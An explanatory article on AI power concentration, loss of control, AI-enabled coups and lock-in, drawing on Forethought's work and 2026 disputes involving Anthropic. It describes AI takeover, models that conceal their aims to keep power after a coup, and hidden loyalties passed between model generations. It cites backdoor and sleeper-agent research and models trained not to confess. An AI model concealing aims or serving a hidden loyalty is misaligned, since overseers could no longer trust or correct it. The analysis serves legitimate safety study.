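# Advanced AI controlled by a few people or by no one: the extinction arguments and the case for a controlled transition

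## What it means to control advanced AI, and who controls it now

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write software, find security flaws in computer networks and do a growing share of the research used to build their successors. The companies that develop them hope to build *advanced AI*, which would match or exceed human experts in most intellectual work, including AI research. Some also aim to build *superintelligence*, which would far exceed the best humans in nearly every intellectual field.

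One fear about such systems is that a very small group of people will control them, and through them everyone else. The opposite fear is that nobody will control them. Either outcome could in principle lead to an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or some other permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. A less obvious form than extinction is bad *lock-in*, where lock-in means a state in which nobody can change the regime or the prevailing values any more. People who take both fears seriously tend to argue for a *controlled transition*, a path to advanced AI on which each step is taken only once agreed conditions of safety, accountability and shared benefit are met.

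### Technical control and political control

Control of AI can be technical or political. *Technical control* is the ability of an AI system's operators to direct it, correct it and shut it down. *Political control* is the ability of other people and institutions to hold those operators to account. An engineer who can switch a model off has technical control, and a court, board or legislature that can make the engineer do it has political control. These institutions have little political control if the engineer can't switch the model off.

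The table combines the two to show the outcomes that matter here. It has three rows because it makes a difference whether a few people or a great many can direct the AI.

| Who can direct and stop the AI | Others can hold these people to account | Nobody can hold them to account |
|---|---|---|
| One person or a small group | Accountable control | Narrow control |
| Very many separate users | Accountable control, as with cars | Spread beyond anyone's control |
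| Nobody | Loss of control: institutions can punish the developer but cannot stop the system | Loss of control |

*Narrow control* is technical control by one person or a small group whom nobody else can effectively restrain. *Loss of control* means that no human can reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system that matters. One possible cause is *misaligned AI*, which pursues aims its developers did not intend. The extreme result is *AI takeover*, in which AI systems acting against human wishes seize decisive power. *Ungoverned AI* is a broader term for powerful AI that no institution can restrain, because it has either escaped control or spread too widely.

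An AI that does exactly what a dictator asks would pass an engineer's test of control, because it follows instructions, accepts correction and shuts down on command. It would also be a very bad case of narrow control. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. An obedient machine that can replace them removes a reason to bargain with anybody, and the argument about AI-assisted coups depends on this point. So even if a developer assures the public that its model is "aligned", it may not have said whose wishes the model is aligned with.

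It is harder to say whether a company has control when its AI builds its own successor. Suppose the AI proposes ten thousand changes a week, and a dozen engineers approve them without being able to explain what most of them do. The engineers still have formal authority. But technical control is an ability, and they have it only if they would notice a change they'd object to and could undo it. Otherwise the company has already lost control, even if the successor turns out to be harmless. This consequence of the definition is slightly uncomfortable, but a term that applied only after harm occurred would be useless as a warning.

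The developer of an *open-weight model* has published its trained parameters, or "weights", so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. Users have full technical control over their own copies, but nobody controls the model as a whole because nobody can recall the copies. Whether this amounts to ungoverned AI depends on what the model can do. Prosecutors can charge someone who commits fraud with an open-weight model much as they would someone who used a telephone. That may be enough for weak models, but not for models where a single copy can do irreparable damage.

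The table is least useful for describing an economy run by many AI systems that each obey their owner. Each system, taken alone, sits in an "accountable" cell because its owner can switch it off and the law can hold the owner responsible. Yet if firms that keep people involved in decisions lose out to firms that don't, people may end up with little say over the economy even if no system ever disobeys. This is called *gradual disempowerment*, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture, without any seizure of power. The distinction between technical and political control is useful for single systems, but it doesn't capture this problem, because control over each system doesn't amount to control over the whole economy.

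### Companies, boards and chips

A *frontier developer* is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI systems of its time. In late 2026, a reasonable list includes five American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) reports that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart, and that Anthropic estimates the large Chinese developers are six to twelve months behind it. Anthropic competes with these developers, so its estimate deserves some caution.

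These companies differ in who can overrule the people at the top. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes through a special class of shares, so he can replace any board that might dismiss him. Google's parent, Alphabet, has a similar arrangement, but its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the votes, not the chief executive. Musk controls his own company. OpenAI and Anthropic set up more unusual checks. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors. Anthropic created a trust with the power to elect most of its board, and the trust's members have no financial stake in the company.

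OpenAI's nonprofit board has used its power against a chief executive once, when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. He was back within a week, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. A formal power to dismiss is weaker than it looks if employees and investors side with the person dismissed. Anthropic has since listed its shares on the stock market, which brings in outside shareholders and legal disclosure duties, though shareholders mostly want things other than restraint from a company.

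Control is even more concentrated in the supply of *compute*, the specialised chips and processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. Suppliers and developers also own stakes in each other. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Amazon is both a major investor in Anthropic and a provider of its compute.

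*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November in a scandal over his links to a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, while the board was reportedly preparing to remove him. The board reinstated him eleven days later, after President Donald Trump, who had no statutory role in the decision, lobbied the directors in person.

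Governments have more practice restricting chips than any other part of AI development. The US Commerce Department licenses sales of advanced chips to China, and Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, none of which had shipped as of that month. On 16 November the department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. Such decisions help determine how many frontier developers there are and in which countries.

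### What a government can order: the June 2026 restriction

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including its own foreign employees, from its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share one underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable to the public with safeguards and had given a smaller group access to Mythos, with some of those safeguards lifted. Because Anthropic could not reliably determine its users' nationalities, it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

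The dispute was about a *jailbreak*, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Rozenshtein relates the government's side, in which the former White House AI adviser David Sacks described a demonstration by a trusted partner of both parties (reportedly Amazon) that unlocked something close to a cyber weapon. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, that the flaws it found were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Nobody outside the two parties could check which account was more accurate.

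The order's legal basis was doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a single company needs a licence for a certain export, effective immediately. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions cited in it. One, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. But the order covered all foreign nationals and did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. The other, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

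Even if the models count as controlled technology, it is unclear whether answering a user's question exports anything. American law treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. But a user of Fable sees only replies, not the weights or source code, and Harvard Law Review notes that Commerce itself said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. Commerce would probably respond by citing *distillation*, the practice of putting huge numbers of questions to a model and training a rival on the answers. Rozenshtein also suggests that some answers are themselves controlled "technology" because they help someone build tools for a cyberattack, but the letter named the models, not any class of answers. Rozenshtein found the framework plausible on its face, but noted that the House of Representatives had thought it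 necessary in January to pass a bill extending export law to remote access.

The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on 1 July, so the restriction lasted 18 days. Under the terms reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the option of reimposing the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), though engineers usually use the word in a different sense.

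So outsiders can quickly restrain a frontier developer, which counts against the idea that these companies already answer to no one. But political control can itself be narrow. A few officials imposed this restraint through a confidential letter, based on evidence they did not publish, and customers all over the world lost access because of one government's decision. The restraint also depended on the weights being on Anthropic's own servers. If the company had published them, the letter would have achieved almost nothing.

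Most of the US government's other powers over frontier models depend on developers' consent. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers may offer new models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, as Sobhan also reports. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), would go further. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill was still in committee in late November. Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January but will lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, and Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms,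 Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) predicts hearings and budget fights more than new statutes.

The June letter dealt with access to two finished models, and the Kill Switch bill covers systems that a company offers to others. Neither would do much about a model that a developer trains and keeps for its own use, which is the kind of model the next argument depends on.

### The intelligence explosion

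An *intelligence explosion* is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that results when AI does the work of improving AI. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. In a toy model, let *I* be total research effort so far and *A* the quality of AI software, with *A* = *I*^*r*, so that doubling total effort doubles quality *r* times. Once AI does the research, the effort added each month is proportional to *A*, so total effort grows at a percentage rate proportional to *I*^(*r*−1). Each doubling then comes sooner than the last if *r* is above 1, and takes longer if *r* is below 1, however good the AI gets. The model ignores hardware, so if research also needs experiments, and the compute for them grows slowly, the feedback is weaker than the formula suggests.

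The prospect of faster AI research adds to the fears of both narrow control and loss of control. If two developers are three months apart and only the leader's pace doubles, the leader will be fifteen months ahead after a year, measured at the old pace. A gap of that size might be enough for narrow control. Rivals with similar tools would speed up too, so the gap widens only if one developer speeds up first and keeps the gains inside the company. Loss of control is a concern because human checks would still take time. Dima reports that Anthropic said on 30 November that it would spend six extra weeks on each new model before large-scale training, at least until January. At a doubled pace, a six-week delay means forgoing twelve weeks of progress at the old rate, so the faster research goes, the more progress a developer gives up for each check.

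According to an index Anthropic published in September 2026, its Claude models "lead" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic put the share below 1% in February. The figure is hard to interpret because the company used its own models to make the ratings, and the share of tasks Claude leads is weak evidence of how much faster the work is moving overall.

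Better evidence came on 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and its researchers spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. They estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They credited roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, as Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* notes, and gave a wider overall range for the acceleration, from 1.3 to 3 times.

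Human researchers still run the process and use the models mostly as assistants. In informal polls, staff with access to the most capable internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive, far above the factor of 1.9 estimated from the benchmark trend. Timing may explain part of the gap, since the polls describe October and the trend covers a whole year, and staff may well overestimate how much the model helps. But both figures could also be right. If AI makes half of the work twelve times faster and doesn't speed up the other half, the work as a whole goes only about 1.85 times faster, and even an infinitely fast AI could only double the overall speed. In that case, an explosion could not happen until AI took over the half that people still do. The Indian Express quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

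Anthropic's own statements have been more guarded. Its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. When it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, which does not establish a doubling, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. By early November the company was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks it already has, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk,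 but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The sceptical reading has some support. The lower end of METR's interval is well short of a doubling. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real gain, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. thezvi grants that someone who looks only at released models could see a single jump, with Mythos, and no change of pace after it. The acceleration appears when the data include unreleased models, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October.

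A compounding gain differs from a one-off gain in that the pace keeps rising, and a single year of data can't show whether it will. Cotra's extrapolation, which she calls naive, reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR, which Anthropic had invited in, reported no sign of significant bottlenecks, which favours compounding. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and, as thezvi complains, used it on the analysis of bottlenecks. METR disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers. In a reply quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

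## How a small group could use AI to seize power

A coup is an illegal seizure of state power, usually by people who already hold some of it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the most detailed case that AI could enable one in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The argument runs roughly like this:

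1. Every ruler needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers.
2. Advanced AI could do these people's work.
3. A leader could make that AI obey one person, or keep the best of it from everyone else.
4. So a leader could seize a state, and keep it, with hardly any human allies.

The three authors have in mind AI that beats top human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. For some routes to power, they also have in mind robots that can fully replace soldiers. They don't claim that today's systems are good enough. Most of the dispute is about premise 3, though premise 1 is also more complicated than it looks.

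### Why coups have needed people

It doesn't take many people to start a coup. Forethought lists 150 soldiers who overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon, 60 who deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey in 1967, and ten who carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. The plotters need everyone else to do nothing. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains this using the work of political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers want to end up on the winning side without a bloodbath, so each does what he expects the others to do. The plotters capture a radio station and announce that the army is behind them, and if nobody contradicts them, the announcement more or less comes true. A tenth of an army can win this way even if most of the rest preferred the old government.

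The bluff can also fail. French troops put Gabon's president, M'Ba, back in office within days, and Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back after discontent had spread through much of society. So a ruler depends fairly little on other people on the day of the coup, but much more afterwards, when somebody has to run the ports and collect taxes. Machines that obey one person could replace the determined minority that carries out the coup, and an AI workforce could then make a general strike ineffective, perhaps indefinitely.

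Davidson worries more about the *executive coup*, in which an elected leader removes the checks on his power one by one, as happened in Venezuela. Mature democracies have resisted military coups very well and executive coups less well. In the United States, soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, so a president who wanted to rule by force would get little help from them. If machines replaced enough of those soldiers, his chances would depend heavily on whose orders the machines were built to prioritize.

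### How large an AI workforce could be

To illustrate premise 2, Forethought estimates how many AI workers a single project could run by 2030. It divides the project's total compute by the compute one copy needs to do a person's work, which gives 1 to 10 billion copies. It then multiplies by about five, because software can work all 8,760 hours of the year while the average American works about 1,800. That equals 5 to 50 billion human workers.

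Much of the uncertainty is in how much compute each copy needs. The calculation assumes that AI gets as much done per operation as a human brain does, and Forethought uses estimates of the brain's computation that run from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Ten billion copies need 10^23 operations a second in total at the low estimate. At the high estimate, the same hardware runs only a million copies, equal to five million workers, which a footnote in the report gives as the lower bound. A middle estimate of 10^15 gives 500 million workers. The figure of 5 to 50 billion is therefore the top of a range that spans a factor of ten thousand.

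The hardware is a big assumption as well. To reach 10^23 operations a second, a project would need roughly a hundred million of Nvidia's H100 chips (the standard AI chip of 2023) running at full speed, all of them used to run copies rather than to train new models or serve customers. Copies of one model also share its blind spots, so a billion of them may be less useful than a billion different people. Physical work would also require robots. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, which could fall below $1 with mass production, but only after much technical progress.

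Still, the argument can hold with much smaller numbers. About 20 million full-time equivalents work in research and development worldwide, so even five million tireless AI experts would give the group controlling them an enormous advantage. A plotter who needs only a few battalions and a good planning staff wouldn't need billions of them.

### AI that obeys one leader

Forethought uses the term "singular loyalty" for AI that openly puts one leader's orders first. Such AI could arise without anyone intending a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company trains AI engineers to follow any legal instruction because managers think further ethical limits would hurt productivity. In another, a military buys robots during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first if they conflict.

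Forethought recommends building AI that refuses unlawful orders. Forethought also expects some pressure for such AI, especially in the armed forces. But the law gives limited protection, partly because a leader carrying out an executive coup changes the law along the way. Davidson told AXRP that current US law might well allow someone to program military robots simply to follow the commander in chief. A leader with enough compute could also search for a legal argument that works on the machines, such as a loophole that no human officer would take seriously.

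Refusal may not be enough. Davidson points out that if 10% of the machines secretly obey the plotter and the other 90% do nothing in a constitutional crisis, the plotter wins. To prevent that, some of the machines would have to resist, but few people would be comfortable with an army that decides for itself when to fight its commander. Forethought suggests splitting command instead, so that no single person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup. This seems more promising than relying on the machines' legal judgment, since it is close to how armies already work.

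### Exclusive access, and what Mythos adds

A leader with much better AI than anyone else could also gain power by using it to plan strategy, break into computer systems or design weapons. This wouldn't depend on whether the AI in government offices and barracks was loyal.

Rival developers matter most here, because several groups with similar AI can check each other. The leading American companies are only months apart, and Forethought concedes that cheaper imitators often match frontier models within a year or two. It also counts more than twenty groups that have trained near-frontier models since 2020, up from four in the two decades before. Theft of model weights could spread the technology further.

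Forethought replies that a lead of a few months could come to matter far more. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI completely takes over AI research, software alone will deliver as much progress as three years at recent rates. A four-month lead would then be comparable to the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. This is one researcher's forecast, and METR measured a far smaller acceleration at Anthropic this year, with people still running the research. So competition looks like good protection today, but it may not remain so. It also helps less against a head of state, who may be able to restrict every company at once, much as the US government restricted Anthropic in June.

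Access can narrow inside a company too. Many employees can now use internal models with few safeguards. As models become more dangerous, security becomes a good reason to limit the best ones to a handful of executives or officials, but someone who wanted exclusive access could also use security as a pretext.

In spring 2026 Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous for general release because it could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave early access to selected firms, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems first. On one reading, Mythos reduces the number of accomplices a plotter needs to disrupt communications or infrastructure at a decisive moment, and Glasswing reduces that danger by giving defenders a head start. But Glasswing also let one private company decide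 which defenders got that head start.

Both points seem right, but what they describe falls well short of a coup. Disrupting a country's networks doesn't give anyone command of its army, and no army yet relies so heavily on autonomous machines that hacking them would give the hackers control of the country. Mythos makes the hacking step more plausible, but the other steps are about as plausible as before.

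### Hidden loyalties

A hidden loyalty is harder to guard against than an open one, because the AI appears to serve the law and its official users while it works for someone else. Forethought thinks company heads are the people most likely to install one. Once AI does most of the work of building AI, a company head could order the current generation to put this loyalty into the next, and would have to give the order only once. Each generation would pass the loyalty to its successor, until descendants of the original system were running offices and weapons.

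Researchers have tested parts of this. In the "sleeper agents" study of 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. The standard safety training of the time failed to remove the behaviour, and one form of it taught the models to hide the behaviour better. Alexandra Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that outsiders might also be able to plant a simple trigger by doctoring a small number of training documents. The number needed hardly grew with the size of the model. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, which is a much simpler behaviour than loyalty.

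Researchers have had some success in detecting hidden aims. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim, and three of the four teams asked to find it succeeded. The team that failed could only talk to the model, whereas the others could also study its weights and training data. *AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, is a larger test of 56 models with planted behaviours, including secret loyalties to particular countries. An AI investigator's success varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour, and further training the models not to confess made it harder to find.

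It is unclear whether this evidence strengthens or weakens the coup argument. The planted behaviours were crude. The argument also depends on a model passing a general loyalty on to its successors, which none of these studies tested. This suggests that hidden loyalties are harder to create than the argument implies. But the investigators had advantages they would lack in a real case. They knew there was probably something to find, and the people who planted it wanted a fair test. A dishonest company head would control the data that the successful teams in 2025 relied on.

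### Two routes to power

Suppose the head of a leading AI company wants to take over the state. She first replaces senior engineers with AI that follows her instructions. Employees and the board could object, but this would look like ordinary automation, and every rival would be doing the same. Then she orders the AI to build a hidden loyalty to her into its successor. For this she needs AI that will comply, activity logs that nobody else reads, and auditors who can't see the training data. A single security engineer could expose her at this stage, so it is probably the best time to stop her, long before any soldiers are involved.

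If she gets past it, the armed forces or their contractors buy systems that her models helped to design. Military testers could still detect the systems' loyalty to her if they know as much about AI as her company does. If the company is far ahead, they may have to use her own models to inspect the systems. If the testers miss the loyalty, only human troops, machines from an independent supplier or a hard-wired off switch could stop her.

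Forethought also describes a route that avoids the armed forces, in which she owns automated factories that make civilian robots and switches the factories to making weapons before anyone reacts. This route seems the least plausible, since factories need land, power and materials that inspectors can see. It is more plausible if her company already dominates much of industry.

A head of state has less to hide. He starts by automating ministries with AI that puts his directives first. Officials may resign in protest, but that only speeds up their replacement. Judges can rule against him, and legislators can refuse funding. He then uses the best available AI to plan political strategy and look for weak points in the constitution. This is dangerous mainly if the opposition has no comparable AI. During a military crisis, he demands robots that take orders directly from him. Generals, legislators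 and suppliers could refuse, though they would be under heavy pressure to decide quickly. When he declares martial law, human soldiers may refuse to take part. If other commanders still control many of the robots, he would have to disable or hack those robots.

The head of state seems a more likely danger than the company head, at least while the army is still mostly human. He starts with formal authority over the army and can do most of this in public. He fails only if institutions act against him while they still can, whereas the company head fails if one honest person finds out in time.

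A plotter could attempt either plan before researchers have learned how to make AI reliably do what its master wants, because the plotter needs only to believe that the AI is reliable. Some people conclude that a coup is impossible until then, since both plans seem to need AI that really is reliable. Forethought accepts that obviously misaligned AI would deter plotters. But AI that conceals its own aims might help overthrow the government and later keep the power for itself. The plotter would struggle to prevent this, because most of the people who could help supervise the AI would oppose the plot.

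### Rules, audits and shared access

Forethought wants developers to publish rules that forbid their models from helping with coups, and to train the models to follow them. Anthropic has done some of this. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, instructs the model to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, though the company has said that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the document. Forethought's main worry about such rules is that the wrong person could remove them. It hopes that if the rules are already in place and barely reduce productivity, they will be hard to remove without attracting attention.

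Rules also have to cover requests that look innocent. Finding a security flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it. Training a model without safeguards might be part of a plot or a routine safety test. Forethought suggests allowing such work by default, logging it, and later checking it against the person's official duties, which only helps if someone outside the leader's circle reads the logs.

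Independent auditors could check a model for hidden loyalties. They would need its weights, its training data and preferably the code with its full change history, which is far more than companies usually show outsiders. METR's study inside Anthropic is a useful precedent, but it was about the speed of research. Anthropic could also redact the report, whereas auditors who find something alarming have to be able to tell people about it.

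Forethought also proposes sharing strong capabilities with many independent parties, including legislators of several parties, employees, auditors and journalists. If a capability is too dangerous to share, they should at least be able to see how others use it. Glasswing was a limited form of sharing, but Anthropic chose the partners, and the June restriction cut them off too. Shared access currently lasts only while the company and the government both permit it, even though it is meant to restrain them.

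### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Forethought had also recommended that AI companies write limits into their government contracts. Anthropic insisted on two such limits in its negotiations with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. It wanted to prohibit the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, even where such use was lawful. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), published on 27 February, months of talks broke down over these two exceptions.

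PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that Hegseth wanted suppliers to accept "all lawful uses". He threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic comply, according to TechRadar, and then moved to designate the company a supply chain risk. The following week, Anthropic stressed that operational decisions belonged to the military and that its exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas".

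The courts have split. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, found one designation unlawful under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a statute that deals mainly with malicious or adversarial conduct. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel exclusion under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which, as PJ Media explains, covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology. The ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but doesn't ban Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

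Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block tasks the department considered authorised. The majority didn't doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

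Nobody in this case was accused of planning a coup, and the department said it wanted only lawful uses. The case is still a discouraging test of Forethought's safeguards, because Anthropic kept its limits and lost the customer. According to PJ Media, the court record describes Claude refusing some requests that involved threat assessments and classified documents, and the majority treated this kind of unpredictability as a legitimate security concern. A model that refused to take part in a coup would seem unpredictable in much the same way to the person giving the order.

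The dispute also shows that two of the safeguards conflict. Forethought wants armed forces to buy AI from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's AI can't spread through the whole military. (A single national project would rule out having several suppliers.) But a government with several suppliers can drop any that insists on contractual limits, so those limits would hold only if every capable supplier insisted on them or the legislature required them of all suppliers by law.

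The department's worry also has some merit. A company that can change how the army's software behaves has a kind of power over the army, which is the danger in the story of the company head. But Anthropic announced its restrictions and argued for them in public, while a hidden loyalty works only if nobody knows about it. Henderson's reading of the statute allows for that distinction. The majority's does not, so a supplier that states its limits openly risks exclusion, and one that conceals a loyalty runs that risk only if someone discovers the loyalty.

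## Whether rule by a few could become permanent

Someone who used AI to seize a state would still have to keep control of it. Tyrannies have been temporary so far because dictators die, quarrel with their generals, wreck their economies and lose wars. The fear of lock-in is that advanced AI could remove enough of these weaknesses for one regime to last indefinitely.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the extreme case a *singleton* in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). It is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, strong enough to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom thinks that a singleton will probably form eventually, and he sees advantages in a good one, which could end arms races. A bad one worries him because there would be no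 other states to expose or limit its failures. When one state among many adopts ruinous policies, competitors overtake it, some of its people leave, and the rest can see that foreigners live better.

### What has ended tyrannies

The economist Bryan Caplan concludes in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), that totalitarian regimes were short-lived mostly by luck rather than necessity, though he admits that there are few cases to go on. He means regimes that tried to remake human nature, such as Stalin's and Mao's, and not ordinary authoritarian governments, which have often lasted a long time.

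Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and Caplan thinks they might still be in power if medicine could have kept them in peak condition. AI might speed up the development of such medicine, but ageing may matter less than these two cases suggest. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) cites a then unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which estimates that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Most dictators apparently lose power in some other way first.

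Caplan sees succession as the bigger obstacle to permanent rule. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng turned towards markets after Mao, and Gorbachev lost control of his mild reforms. A ruler with advanced AI could screen possible successors for hidden doubts, or leave power to an AI trained on his aims. He might not dare to build that AI, though, because it could also replace him while he was alive. If his instructions don't settle who commands the machines next, his heirs could fight for control of them.

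AI also protects a ruler from defection, since he no longer depends on soldiers and officials who might refuse. But a flaw in one widely copied model could turn all the copies against him at once, whereas human soldiers usually defect a few at a time. Finnveden and colleagues say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty here, because some hacks might do worldwide damage only where power is highly centralised.

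Revolt seldom threatened the worst regimes. After Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep Soviet citizens afraid, so Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make a regime last much longer. Finnveden and colleagues consider assigning an AI to watch each person. They estimate that chips renting for about $10 an hour in 2022 could roughly match a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's output, so the idea depends on computing getting much cheaper. They expect that it will, and that far less surveillance would be enough.

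Economic failure has been a surprisingly weak check on rule by a few. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and the reforms came when conditions were comparatively good. But economic failure did leave these countries behind their neighbours, and officials who saw the difference lost faith in the system. An AI workforce could keep a closed country productive, though it could also spend decades efficiently carrying out a bad plan.

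Foreign rivals are the remaining threat to a permanent regime. Only military defeat removed the Nazis, and Caplan argues that a totalitarian state surrounded by freer ones always faces a dilemma. If it stays open, its future leaders see how others live, and if it closes, it falls behind. A world government would end the dilemma, and a world of a few equally stagnant tyrannies would ease it. Bostrom had suggested that a technological breakthrough might produce a world government by force, but Caplan thought it highly implausible, given modern communications, that the first to make one could keep it to themselves for long enough. He wrote this long before the present AI race, and a fast intelligence explosion would weaken his reply. But rivals with nuclear weapons could deter a conqueror even if their AI were worse. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, calls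 the whole sequence of conquest and entrenchment "a tall order".

Caplan put a 5% chance on a world totalitarian government emerging within a thousand years and then lasting at least another thousand. His figure drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. These are guesses, as he says, but they show how much his estimate depends on whether other countries exist.

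### Keeping a goal for a million years

Finnveden and colleagues make a much stronger claim about duration. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They define AGI as AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They make no claim about how likely anyone is to build such institutions.

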